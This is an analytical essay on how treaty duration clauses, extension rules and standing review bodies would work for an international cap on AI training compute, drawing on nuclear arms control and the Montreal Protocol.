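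The study is good evidence that governments choose end dates for a reason, but it doesn't show whether the choice helped agreements achieve more or last longer. The sample leaves out negotiations that failed and promises that were never legally binding, such as those to keep observing the SALT limits. The coders had to judge uncertainty from background research, often decades later, because many negotiators left no account of what worried them.

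*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample, agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. The political scientist James Fearon had offered an explanation in 1998, that the longer a deal will last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms. Simple subjects may also produce agreements that are both short-lived and quick to negotiate, in which case adding an end date to a difficult treaty would cut negotiating time by less than half.

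### A simple illustration of the best term

The economic theory of contracts, from which Koremenos started, treats the length of a contract as a trade-off. A long term spreads the cost of negotiating over more years, but it keeps the parties bound longer to terms that no longer suit them. The arithmetic below illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers. It is not Koremenos's model or an estimate for any real treaty.

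Suppose the terms are balanced on the first day and the imbalance between the parties then grows at a steady rate v a year. Over a term of T years it rises from zero to vT, so it averages vT/2. Each renegotiation costs k and removes the imbalance. Spread over the term, that is k/T a year, which makes the total yearly cost

k/T + vT/2.

The first part falls as the term gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when a slightly longer term would save exactly as much on negotiation as it would lose through imbalance, which happens when k/T² = v/2. Solving for T gives T = √(2k/v). With k = 50:

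| Yearly growth of the imbalance (v) | Best term | Yearly cost at the best term | Yearly cost if the term is 10 years anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √100 = 10 years | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | √25 = 5 years | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | √1 = 1 year | 100 | 505 |

Because of the square root, the best term halves only when the imbalance grows four times as fast. Moderate mistakes in choosing the term add little to the loss. When v is 1, a term of either 5 or 20 years gives a loss of 12.5 a year instead of 10. A ten-year term leads to very large losses only when the subject changes much faster than the drafters expected, which is the worry with AI training.

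The formula's most serious omission is the chance that renegotiation fails. Suppose one renegotiation in five fails, leaving the parties without limits until they agree on a new treaty, and each such gap costs them 750. The average cost of reaching the end of a term is then 50 + 0.2 × 750 = 200, four times as high as before. The best term doubles, from 10 years to 20 when v is 1 and from 5 years to 10 when v is 4.

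These numbers are as arbitrary as the first set, but in general the term should be longer when failure is more likely or more harmful. The fourteen-month gap after START I seems to have done little damage, but nobody yet knows how long the one after New START will last. The chance of failure may also depend on the length of the term, because a party that has pulled far ahead under the old treaty has more to lose from a new one. That would favour renegotiating earlier, before the imbalance becomes too large to bargain over.

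The formula leaves out several other things:

- **Sudden change.** Imbalance may arrive all at once, as it did for New START with the invasion of Ukraine, and no schedule can be set to match that.
- **Early exit.** A party that finds the imbalance intolerable can withdraw before the term ends.
- **Preparation for the end.** Parties that expect the limits to lapse may start building up while the treaty is still in force.
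- **Changes during the term.** If the parties can adjust the limits cheaply along the way, they have less reason to want an end date.

### Four treaties with other arrangements

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) and Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaties had no end date. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which prohibits most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, had a first term of 25 years. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has no end date, but its members can change its limits.

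| Treaty | Term | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | October 1972 to June 2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | June 1988 to August 2019 | The United States withdrew |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then a conference on extension | Since March 1970 | Members made it permanent in 1995 |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited, with adjustable limits | Since January 1989 | Still in force |

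The ABM Treaty shows how an imbalance can build up in a treaty that never expires. The treaty called for a joint review every five years, and in 1974 the parties amended it to allow each side one defended site instead of two. By the late 1990s the United States wanted to defend its whole territory against a small number of missiles, which the treaty prohibited. It asked Russia to amend the treaty, and Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. The talks had no deadline, and Russia had little reason to give way while the existing limits stayed in force.

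The INF Treaty had unlimited duration. By 1991 the two sides had finished destroying the missiles it banned, and after that it mainly kept them from building more. Its inspections had a fixed term of thirteen years and ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied. Washington also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build such missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left in August. The treaty's unlimited duration did not settle the accusation or oblige either government to stay.

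Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight arms control and environmental agreements, including the ABM Treaty, START I and the Montreal Protocol. None set criteria for ending the treaty altogether, though START I had an end date. Finke also cites a sample of 86 agreements in which a withdrawal notice period of four months falls at the 28th percentile, so New START's three months is shorter than most. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, which gave the other side more time to respond but did not save either treaty.

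Koremenos uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the main case for her model because the negotiators argued openly about its duration. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last forever, but states without nuclear weapons, notably Germany and Italy, refused. They didn't know whether the nuclear powers would disarm, how much inspections would cost their civilian nuclear industries, or which of their neighbours would join. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, told the negotiators that "it is not the lot of man, to pledge eternity". Supporters of an unlimited term replied that a fixed end date would put pressure on members to have nuclear weapons ready by then.

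During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew itself for every member that did not give six months' notice. The final text instead required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. It did not give the conference the option of ending the treaty. The conference could decide by majority, so no single member could block an extension, whereas either government could block one under New START. The treaty had no provision for what would happen if the conference failed to reach a decision.

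Members reviewed the treaty every five years in the meantime. The 1980 review ended without an agreed document because of disputes over disarmament and access to civilian technology. Simmons and Steinberg's reprint of the case quotes an American official who said in 1985 that almost all recent American exports of enriched uranium had gone to members of the treaty, which suggested that joining would not cut a country off from nuclear power. According to interviews with participants in the 1995 conference, nearly all of them arrived in favour of extending the treaty, but they disagreed over whether to make it permanent or renew it every 25 years. They made it permanent, persuaded by a Canadian argument that this would hold the nuclear powers permanently to their promise to disarm.

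Koremenos reads this as evidence that members had learned how the treaty worked, and the record supports her on civilian technology. Her reading is less convincing on disarmament, because that dispute never ended. Members also had other reasons to keep the treaty in 1995, since the Cold War was over and they had no alternative ready. Making the treaty permanent did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal in 2003, though Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

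Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. To speed up cuts in a chemical the protocol already covers, they can adopt an "adjustment" by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members. An adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, without new ratification. The original protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main group of chemicals by 1999. Members changed that in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that governments must ratify, as they did with the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons.

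In the illustration's terms, adjustments make k small, so members can correct the limits often without putting the treaty at risk. But the protocol had advantages that a weapons cap lacks. Industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals, the scientific evidence grew more consistent, and the adjustments tightened the limits. There is little evidence here about whether members would trust a majority to loosen a limit, or whether a nuclear power would let others vote on the size of its arsenal.

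### Did duration make the difference?

The open-ended ABM and INF treaties were in force for almost 30 and 31 years, about twice as long as START I and New START, which had fixed terms and lasted 15 years each. This comparison alone doesn't establish that open-ended treaties generally last longer.

Koremenos (2019) criticises a study by Julian Nyarko that found American treaties stay in force longer than agreements that presidents make without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Nyarko's method treated an agreement that ended on schedule as a failure. Koremenos would instead measure how long the cooperation lasted. Coffee producers and consumers agreed on export quotas in 1962 and revised them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over these revisions. Each agreement was short, but the cooperation lasted about 25 years, and she doubts that it would have started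 if the first quotas had been permanent.

Counted this way, START I, SORT and New START form an unbroken 31-year series, about as long as the INF Treaty lasted. The count is generous because SORT's limit never applied, but it removes most of the apparent advantage of open-ended terms.

A second difficulty is that governments pick the term to suit the subject. Koremenos found that they tend to choose end dates where they expect conditions to change. Fixed-term treaties would therefore end sooner on average even if the end dates had no effect. The treaties also differ in their number of parties. The ABM and INF treaties were essentially between two powers, and one withdrawal was enough to end each of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol have almost every state as a member, so they can survive a departure. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of duration from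 the effect of membership.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an end date does not necessarily doom a treaty. The negotiating records are stronger evidence than the treaties' lifespans because they contain the reasons negotiators gave at the time. Germany and Italy objected to an unlimited Non-Proliferation Treaty during the negotiations, so the 25-year term probably helped bring in members that would otherwise have hesitated or stayed out.

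A proper test would compare treaties with and without end dates that have the same number of parties and the same degree of uncertainty. There may never be enough treaties capping weapons to do this. Only 25 of the 145 agreements in Koremenos's 2009 sample concerned security, and few security agreements set numerical limits on weapons.

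## Extension or fixed renegotiation dates for a cap on AI training

No international agreement limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. By December 2026 the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, had agreed only to talk about AI.

President Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments did set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. They also planned a channel for AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence"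 and Beijing calls it AI.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a limit on training.

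Some laws already use training computation as a threshold, but only to decide which developers have extra duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which soon became outdated. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

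### What the drafts provide

Researchers have drafted terms for a compute cap, and they disagree about how long it should last.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft has no end date. A party could withdraw on six months' notice after stating the extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests, much as in the nuclear treaties. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and Miotti expected them to lower it as training methods improved.

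The draft, though, gives its yearly conference no voting rule and no express power to change the ceiling. That power would belong to an international agency, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. If they never did, the ceiling would presumably stay at 10²⁴. The agency could also remove the ceiling altogether if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build AI at and above the human level.

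Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also start from a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Some models from early 2025 took more computation than this to train, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10²² FLOP.

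Article XV of this draft gives the agreement unlimited duration, but a government could withdraw on twelve months' notice, again by citing extraordinary events. During those months it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or military force. No nuclear treaty in the START series attached such severe consequences to withdrawal.

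Article XIV requires a review conference every three years. Amendments need the consent of an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the ceiling immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Finke, by contrast, proposes a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely relax it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A party could withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a data centre for frontier AI. Finke wanted the other parties to have time to respond if a state outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete.

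Finke rates ways of ending or relaxing a cap against four criteria. A fixed time limit does well on precedent and on verifiability, because anyone can check the date, and gets a medium rating for preserving national sovereignty. It scores low on accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks whether AI development has become safe, and Finke thinks accuracy should count most. Progress in safety research and preparedness scores high on accuracy but low on precedent. The five-year term is therefore mostly a way to allow time for writing better conditions.

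| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, plus two by agreement |
| Review | At least once a year | Every three years | A new body drafts conditions during the term |
| Notice to leave | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |
| If the parties agree on nothing | The old number stays | The old number stays | The cap ends |

Finke's plan is weakest in the fifth year, when governments that have just failed to agree on conditions for relaxing the cap must agree to extend it. They might manage this, since an extension is a much smaller request, but either the United States or China could refuse. Finke suggests that the agreement of only some signatories might be enough to move to the next phase. That would help if a small state were reluctant, but hardly if either superpower were.

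### A number that loosens by itself

A limit of 1,550 deployed warheads allowed about as much destruction in 2026 as in 2011. A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow more capable models over a similar period, because developers keep finding methods and data that produce the same capability from less computation.

Let C be the cap, and suppose that each year this algorithmic progress divides the computation needed for a given capability by r. After t years, a developer training at the cap gets a model that would have needed C × rᵗ of computation with the methods used when the treaty began. The table gives rᵗ, the factor by which an unchanged cap has loosened.

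| Years without a change | Twofold progress a year | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 7,776 |

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the sixfold annual rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, a five-year extension like New START's would leave the cap about 7,800 times looser than the one the parties signed.

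Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that training efficiency improves threefold a year. The twofold column is close to the result of small experiments by Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The experiments used only published methods and at most a hundred-thousandth of the computation that the draft treaties would allow, so the rate for leading companies is probably higher.

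The rate may also change during the treaty. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research. There is some sign of acceleration at OpenAI, which published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict text they have not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Larger training runs also improve prediction, so this isn't a measurement of r, but it is a reason not to put a constant rate into a treaty without a provision for reviewing it.

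Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind current chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals almost two years of ordinary progress at a rate of threefold a year. A conference that met every three years could easily respond too late to such a jump.

The cap also gets harder to enforce as it loosens. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep up to 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 outside the monitored facilities. It treats a cluster that small as harmless because 16 H100s at full rated speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After five years of threefold annual progress, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in three days. After two years of sixfold annual progress, it would take about twenty days. To preserve the cap's original meaning,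 the parties would have to keep lowering both the ceiling and the size of cluster exempt from monitoring, and would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

This is why Scher and colleagues would prohibit research into better training methods, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". If the prohibition worked, r would stay close to 1 and an unchanged cap would remain effective for years. But governments would have to verify what thousands of researchers were doing, which is much harder than counting chips. A treaty that capped computation and left research alone would be easier to sign, but its cap would become less effective over time, as the table shows.

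### Would a cap slow algorithmic progress?

A cap might reduce r even without a ban on research. Many new methods help a great deal only in large training runs. Developers who could not train above 10²⁴ FLOP would discover fewer such methods, and some of the gains that companies have made at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would not carry over to smaller runs. Davidson (2026) examined this effect in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, which asks whether AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone. He concluded that the effect was real but probably small, because AI companies seem to measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs do not grow much in that time.

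AI research also needs a lot of computation, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for it. A ceiling on each training run doesn't limit the number of runs, so a company could still perform thousands of experiments below it. To address this, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company cap the share of its computation used to make models more capable, disclose how it uses its computation, and have auditors check the figures. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64 percent to 19 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year, and they want governments to use that year to arrange something more durable.

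However, a company that cannot train larger models has more reason to train better ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, would lead companies to spend more effort on reinforcement learning. This later stage rewards a model for good answers. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

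A cap without a research ban would plausibly lower r somewhat, though nobody has tested this. Even at twofold a year, the lowest rate in the table, an unchanged cap would be 32 times looser after five years.

### What applies the day after talks fail

The nuclear treaties suggest comparing duration clauses by their default, meaning what binds the parties if they cannot agree. For a compute cap, the comparison also has to include how the default affects the level of the cap.

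| Design | Default when talks fail | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with optional extension, as in New START | The cap ends unless both sides agree to extend it | An extension keeps the number while it loosens, and without one there is no limit |
| Fixed end date, as in the 1972 Interim Agreement | The cap ends, and a new one needs a new agreement | No limit until the new agreement takes effect |
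| Open-ended cap with reviews, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The old number stays | The limit loosens every year |
| Open-ended cap with a standing body that adjusts the number, as in Miotti's plan for an agency | The body goes on adjusting it | The limit can keep its meaning if the body acts in time |

Finke's draft belongs in the first row. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines the last two rows, because its technical body can act alone for only thirty days.

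An open-ended treaty is much less protective as a cap on AI training than it was as a limit on nuclear weapons. Refusing to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty preserved its limits. But a government that wants to train more powerful models can refuse every amendment to an open-ended compute cap and keep its reputation as a loyal member, while the cap loosens a little more each month. A government that wants to keep the original level of restraint has to ask for a lower cap, and may have to offer something in return.

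### The argument for extending an unchanged cap

Speed is the most practical argument for an extension clause. The 2021 extension took effect within eight days of the first exchange of notes, while New START itself took ten months after signature. If a new compute treaty took as long, sixfold progress a year would loosen its cap about 4.5 times before it took effect, and threefold progress about 2.5 times. These estimates exclude the time spent negotiating the level of the cap.

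An extension also keeps the inspectors in place. When START I's inspections stopped in 2009, satellites could still count silos. A gap in monitoring AI training would be harder to repair. Inspectors returning after a year would find data centres full of chips but couldn't easily tell what their owners had trained on them. They would also have lost track of any chips that companies had made or moved during the gap, and each government would suspect the other of hiding some.

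Supporters can add that an outdated cap is better than none. Developers get more capable models from larger training runs and from better methods, and the cap still blocks larger runs. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at the size of the largest current one, methods improved threefold a year, and developers would otherwise have made their runs four times larger each year. Without the cap, the two rates would combine to a factor of 12 a year, and developers would reach the equivalent of 100 times the current run in about 1.9 years. With the cap, they would take about 4.2 years. The extra 2.3 years could be very valuable to people working on safety.

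The reply is that the cap only delays dangerous models, while governments may believe it prevents them. If models become dangerous at 100 times the current level, a government that extended the cap for five years would have agreed to let them appear in the fifth year. The public would see that the treaty was intact and its limit unchanged. New START's limits had defects by 2021, but neither country could reach 3,000 deployed warheads without exceeding them. Under the cap, a developer could go far past the intended limit on AI capability without breaking the treaty.

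An extension clause could make extension less misleading by lowering the cap automatically. For example, the parties might agree in advance that any extension reduces the cap to a tenth of its previous level. They could still extend as quickly as the United States and Russia did in 2021, because their legislatures would already have approved the lower figure. But a government that disliked the lower figure could let the whole cap expire.

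### The argument for a fixed date

Supporters of a fixed renegotiation date start from the same calculation. If a number is badly out of date after three years, the parties should have to choose a new one then. They would also know much more by that time, including how fast methods had improved under the cap and which dangers had appeared. Finke expects governments to change their assessment of AI's risks and benefits faster than in most other areas of policy, and thinks they will therefore want a realistic way out.

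A fixed date would also let the parties correct an unequal bargain, which is why states set end dates in Koremenos's model. A cap counted in FLOP restricts a developer more if its training methods are less efficient. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than its rivals', so a government that knew its companies were behind would expect an identical cap to restrict them more. Companies keep their methods secret, so neither government could be sure when it signed whose companies were ahead. If one country's methods then improved faster, extending the treaty unchanged would prolong an advantage that the other had never agreed to.

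The best argument for an end date may be that governments would sign a treaty that has one. Unlimited duration put off Germany and Italy in the 1960s, when they only had to give up nuclear weapons they did not have. Scher and colleagues are asking the United States and China to accept a halt of unlimited duration in an industry that both consider vital, and to surrender their chips if they leave. They concede that the political will for this does not exist. A five-year cap would commit each government to much less, and it would do more good than an unlimited cap that nobody ratifies.

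Scher and colleagues answer that five years might not be enough. They think a shorter pause could reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and governments can always end a long halt early. This argument is persuasive if governments can choose between a short cap and a long one, but it doesn't help much if the short cap is the only one they will accept.

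A stronger objection is that New START's known expiry date did not produce a successor. A deadline puts pressure only on governments that fear the treaty's expiry. This problem could be worse with AI. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a government that expects to win an unrestricted race has little reason to make concessions to avoid one. China might be equally unworried about expiry if it thought the cap was keeping it behind.

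Deadlines can still work if both governments fear that an uncapped race might end in a catastrophe for everyone. That fear would give them a reason to compromise that Washington and Moscow lacked in 2026. But governments that shared it could probably also agree to an open-ended cap with a procedure for changing the number. A fixed date therefore puts the cap in most danger when one government no longer has that fear.

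### Preparing for the last day

AI developers would know the expiry date years in advance. Finke points out that if they were confident the agreement would lapse, they could spend the final years preparing to expand. They could buy chips, build data centres, collect data and test new methods in runs below the cap. Finke suggests that the parties might have to broaden the restrictions to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies that wanted the cap to end could also concentrate their lobbying on a single decision.

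Preparation matters more for computation than it did for warheads. Under New START, both sides had warheads in storage, but loading them onto a submarine fleet would have taken many months.

A developer could act much sooner. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full rated speed would reach the drafts' cap of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. It would pass 10²⁶, a hundred times the cap, in about twelve days, or a little over three weeks at half speed. Companies that already owned such clusters to serve their customers would not need to build anything. If their code and data were ready, they could start training on the day the treaty ended and have a much more capable model before diplomats had arranged to meet again.

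The fourteen months between START I and New START seem to have done little military harm, but a gap of that length in a compute cap could defeat its purpose, because restoring the cap would not undo the training of a dangerous model. A government can take warheads off its missiles again, and inspectors can count those that remain. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, the parties would need to control every computer that could run a copy of it, which Scher and colleagues say would require far more invasive measures than limits on training.

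These risks call for different treaty lengths. In the earlier illustration of the best treaty length, faster change called for a shorter term and a more harmful gap called for a longer one. AI training has both problems in an extreme form. No single term can solve them, but a treaty can set the numerical limit for a short period while keeping the cap itself in force for a long one.

### Changing the number without ending the cap

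A standing body could revise the ceiling while the treaty remained in force, as members of the Montreal Protocol do. It could act within days of a discovery, and developers would have no deadline to prepare for. Scher and colleagues propose a body that could base its decisions on tests of models trained under the cap, which would show what a given amount of computation could now produce. The cap would also be more likely to survive a period of bad relations, because technical staff with the authority to change it would not need a summit. Russia and the United States could not hold a productive meeting about New START after 2022.

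A great power is unlikely to let officials decide how powerful its AI may be, so Scher and colleagues give the United States and China a veto. But under their rule, an emergency reduction expires after thirty days unless both approve it, so either government can restore the old, looser ceiling by doing nothing.

The opposite rule, under which a reduction stands unless both governments vote to cancel it, would be safer. Each government would then have to trust the officials not to lower the ceiling without good reason or as a favour to the other side. The treaty could reduce that worry by limiting how much the body could lower the ceiling in a year without the governments' approval. National legislatures would be consenting in advance to a range of ceilings, much as the Senate consented in 2010 to a range of end dates.

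Alternatively, the parties could write the reductions into the treaty. START I set three successive warhead limits over seven years, and the governments did not have to agree to each step again. A compute cap could fall to a third of its level every year unless both governments decided otherwise. The schedule would not match the actual rate of improvement in training methods, but it would be much closer than a fixed cap. If methods improved sixfold a year, the cap would be 32 times too loose after five years, compared with 7,776 times for a fixed cap. If they improved only twofold a year, it would be about eight times too strict, and the government that wanted more training would have to make the case for raising it.

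Under the strict schedule in the drafts, the cap would fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require a report. That would ban many harmless projects, from medical research to self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for such work, but each exception takes time to approve, and a government could use it to hide a forbidden project.

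The parties might also avoid some of the erosion by limiting something other than computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on how well their models predict text, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models better. Better methods would not loosen such a limit during pretraining, because it measures how well the model predicts text, however it was trained. But Kaplan points out that the limit does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same prediction scores. On a general index of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

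A direct limit on dangerous capabilities would be better still, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one. But they point out that a model's capabilities can't be confidently predicted before training, while the number of operations can be counted in advance. Finke adds that developers could exploit any imprecise definition of a capability. For now a compute cap is easier to verify, which is a good reason to begin with one and let a standing body replace the measure later.

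Inspections could continue after the cap ends. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would in practice put different parts of their plan into separate agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. A permanent agreement on declaring chips, tracking new ones and admitting inspectors could then survive if talks about the cap collapsed. The 1988 agreement on notifying missile launches, which outlived START I, is a modest precedent. Inspectors could not stop a training run without a cap to enforce, but each government would at least know about the other's largest runs, and the two would not have to rebuild their records before agreeing on a new cap.

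None of these arrangements can hold a government that is determined to leave. If a standing body or a schedule pushed the ceiling below what one superpower would tolerate, that superpower could withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It would have to give notice and explain itself, which a government waiting for an expiry date never has to do. During the four, six or twelve months of notice, the other side could prepare for a race or try to persuade it to stay. Notice is an advantage over a lapse only if the inspectors stay until the last day and the departing government does not exceed the cap before then.
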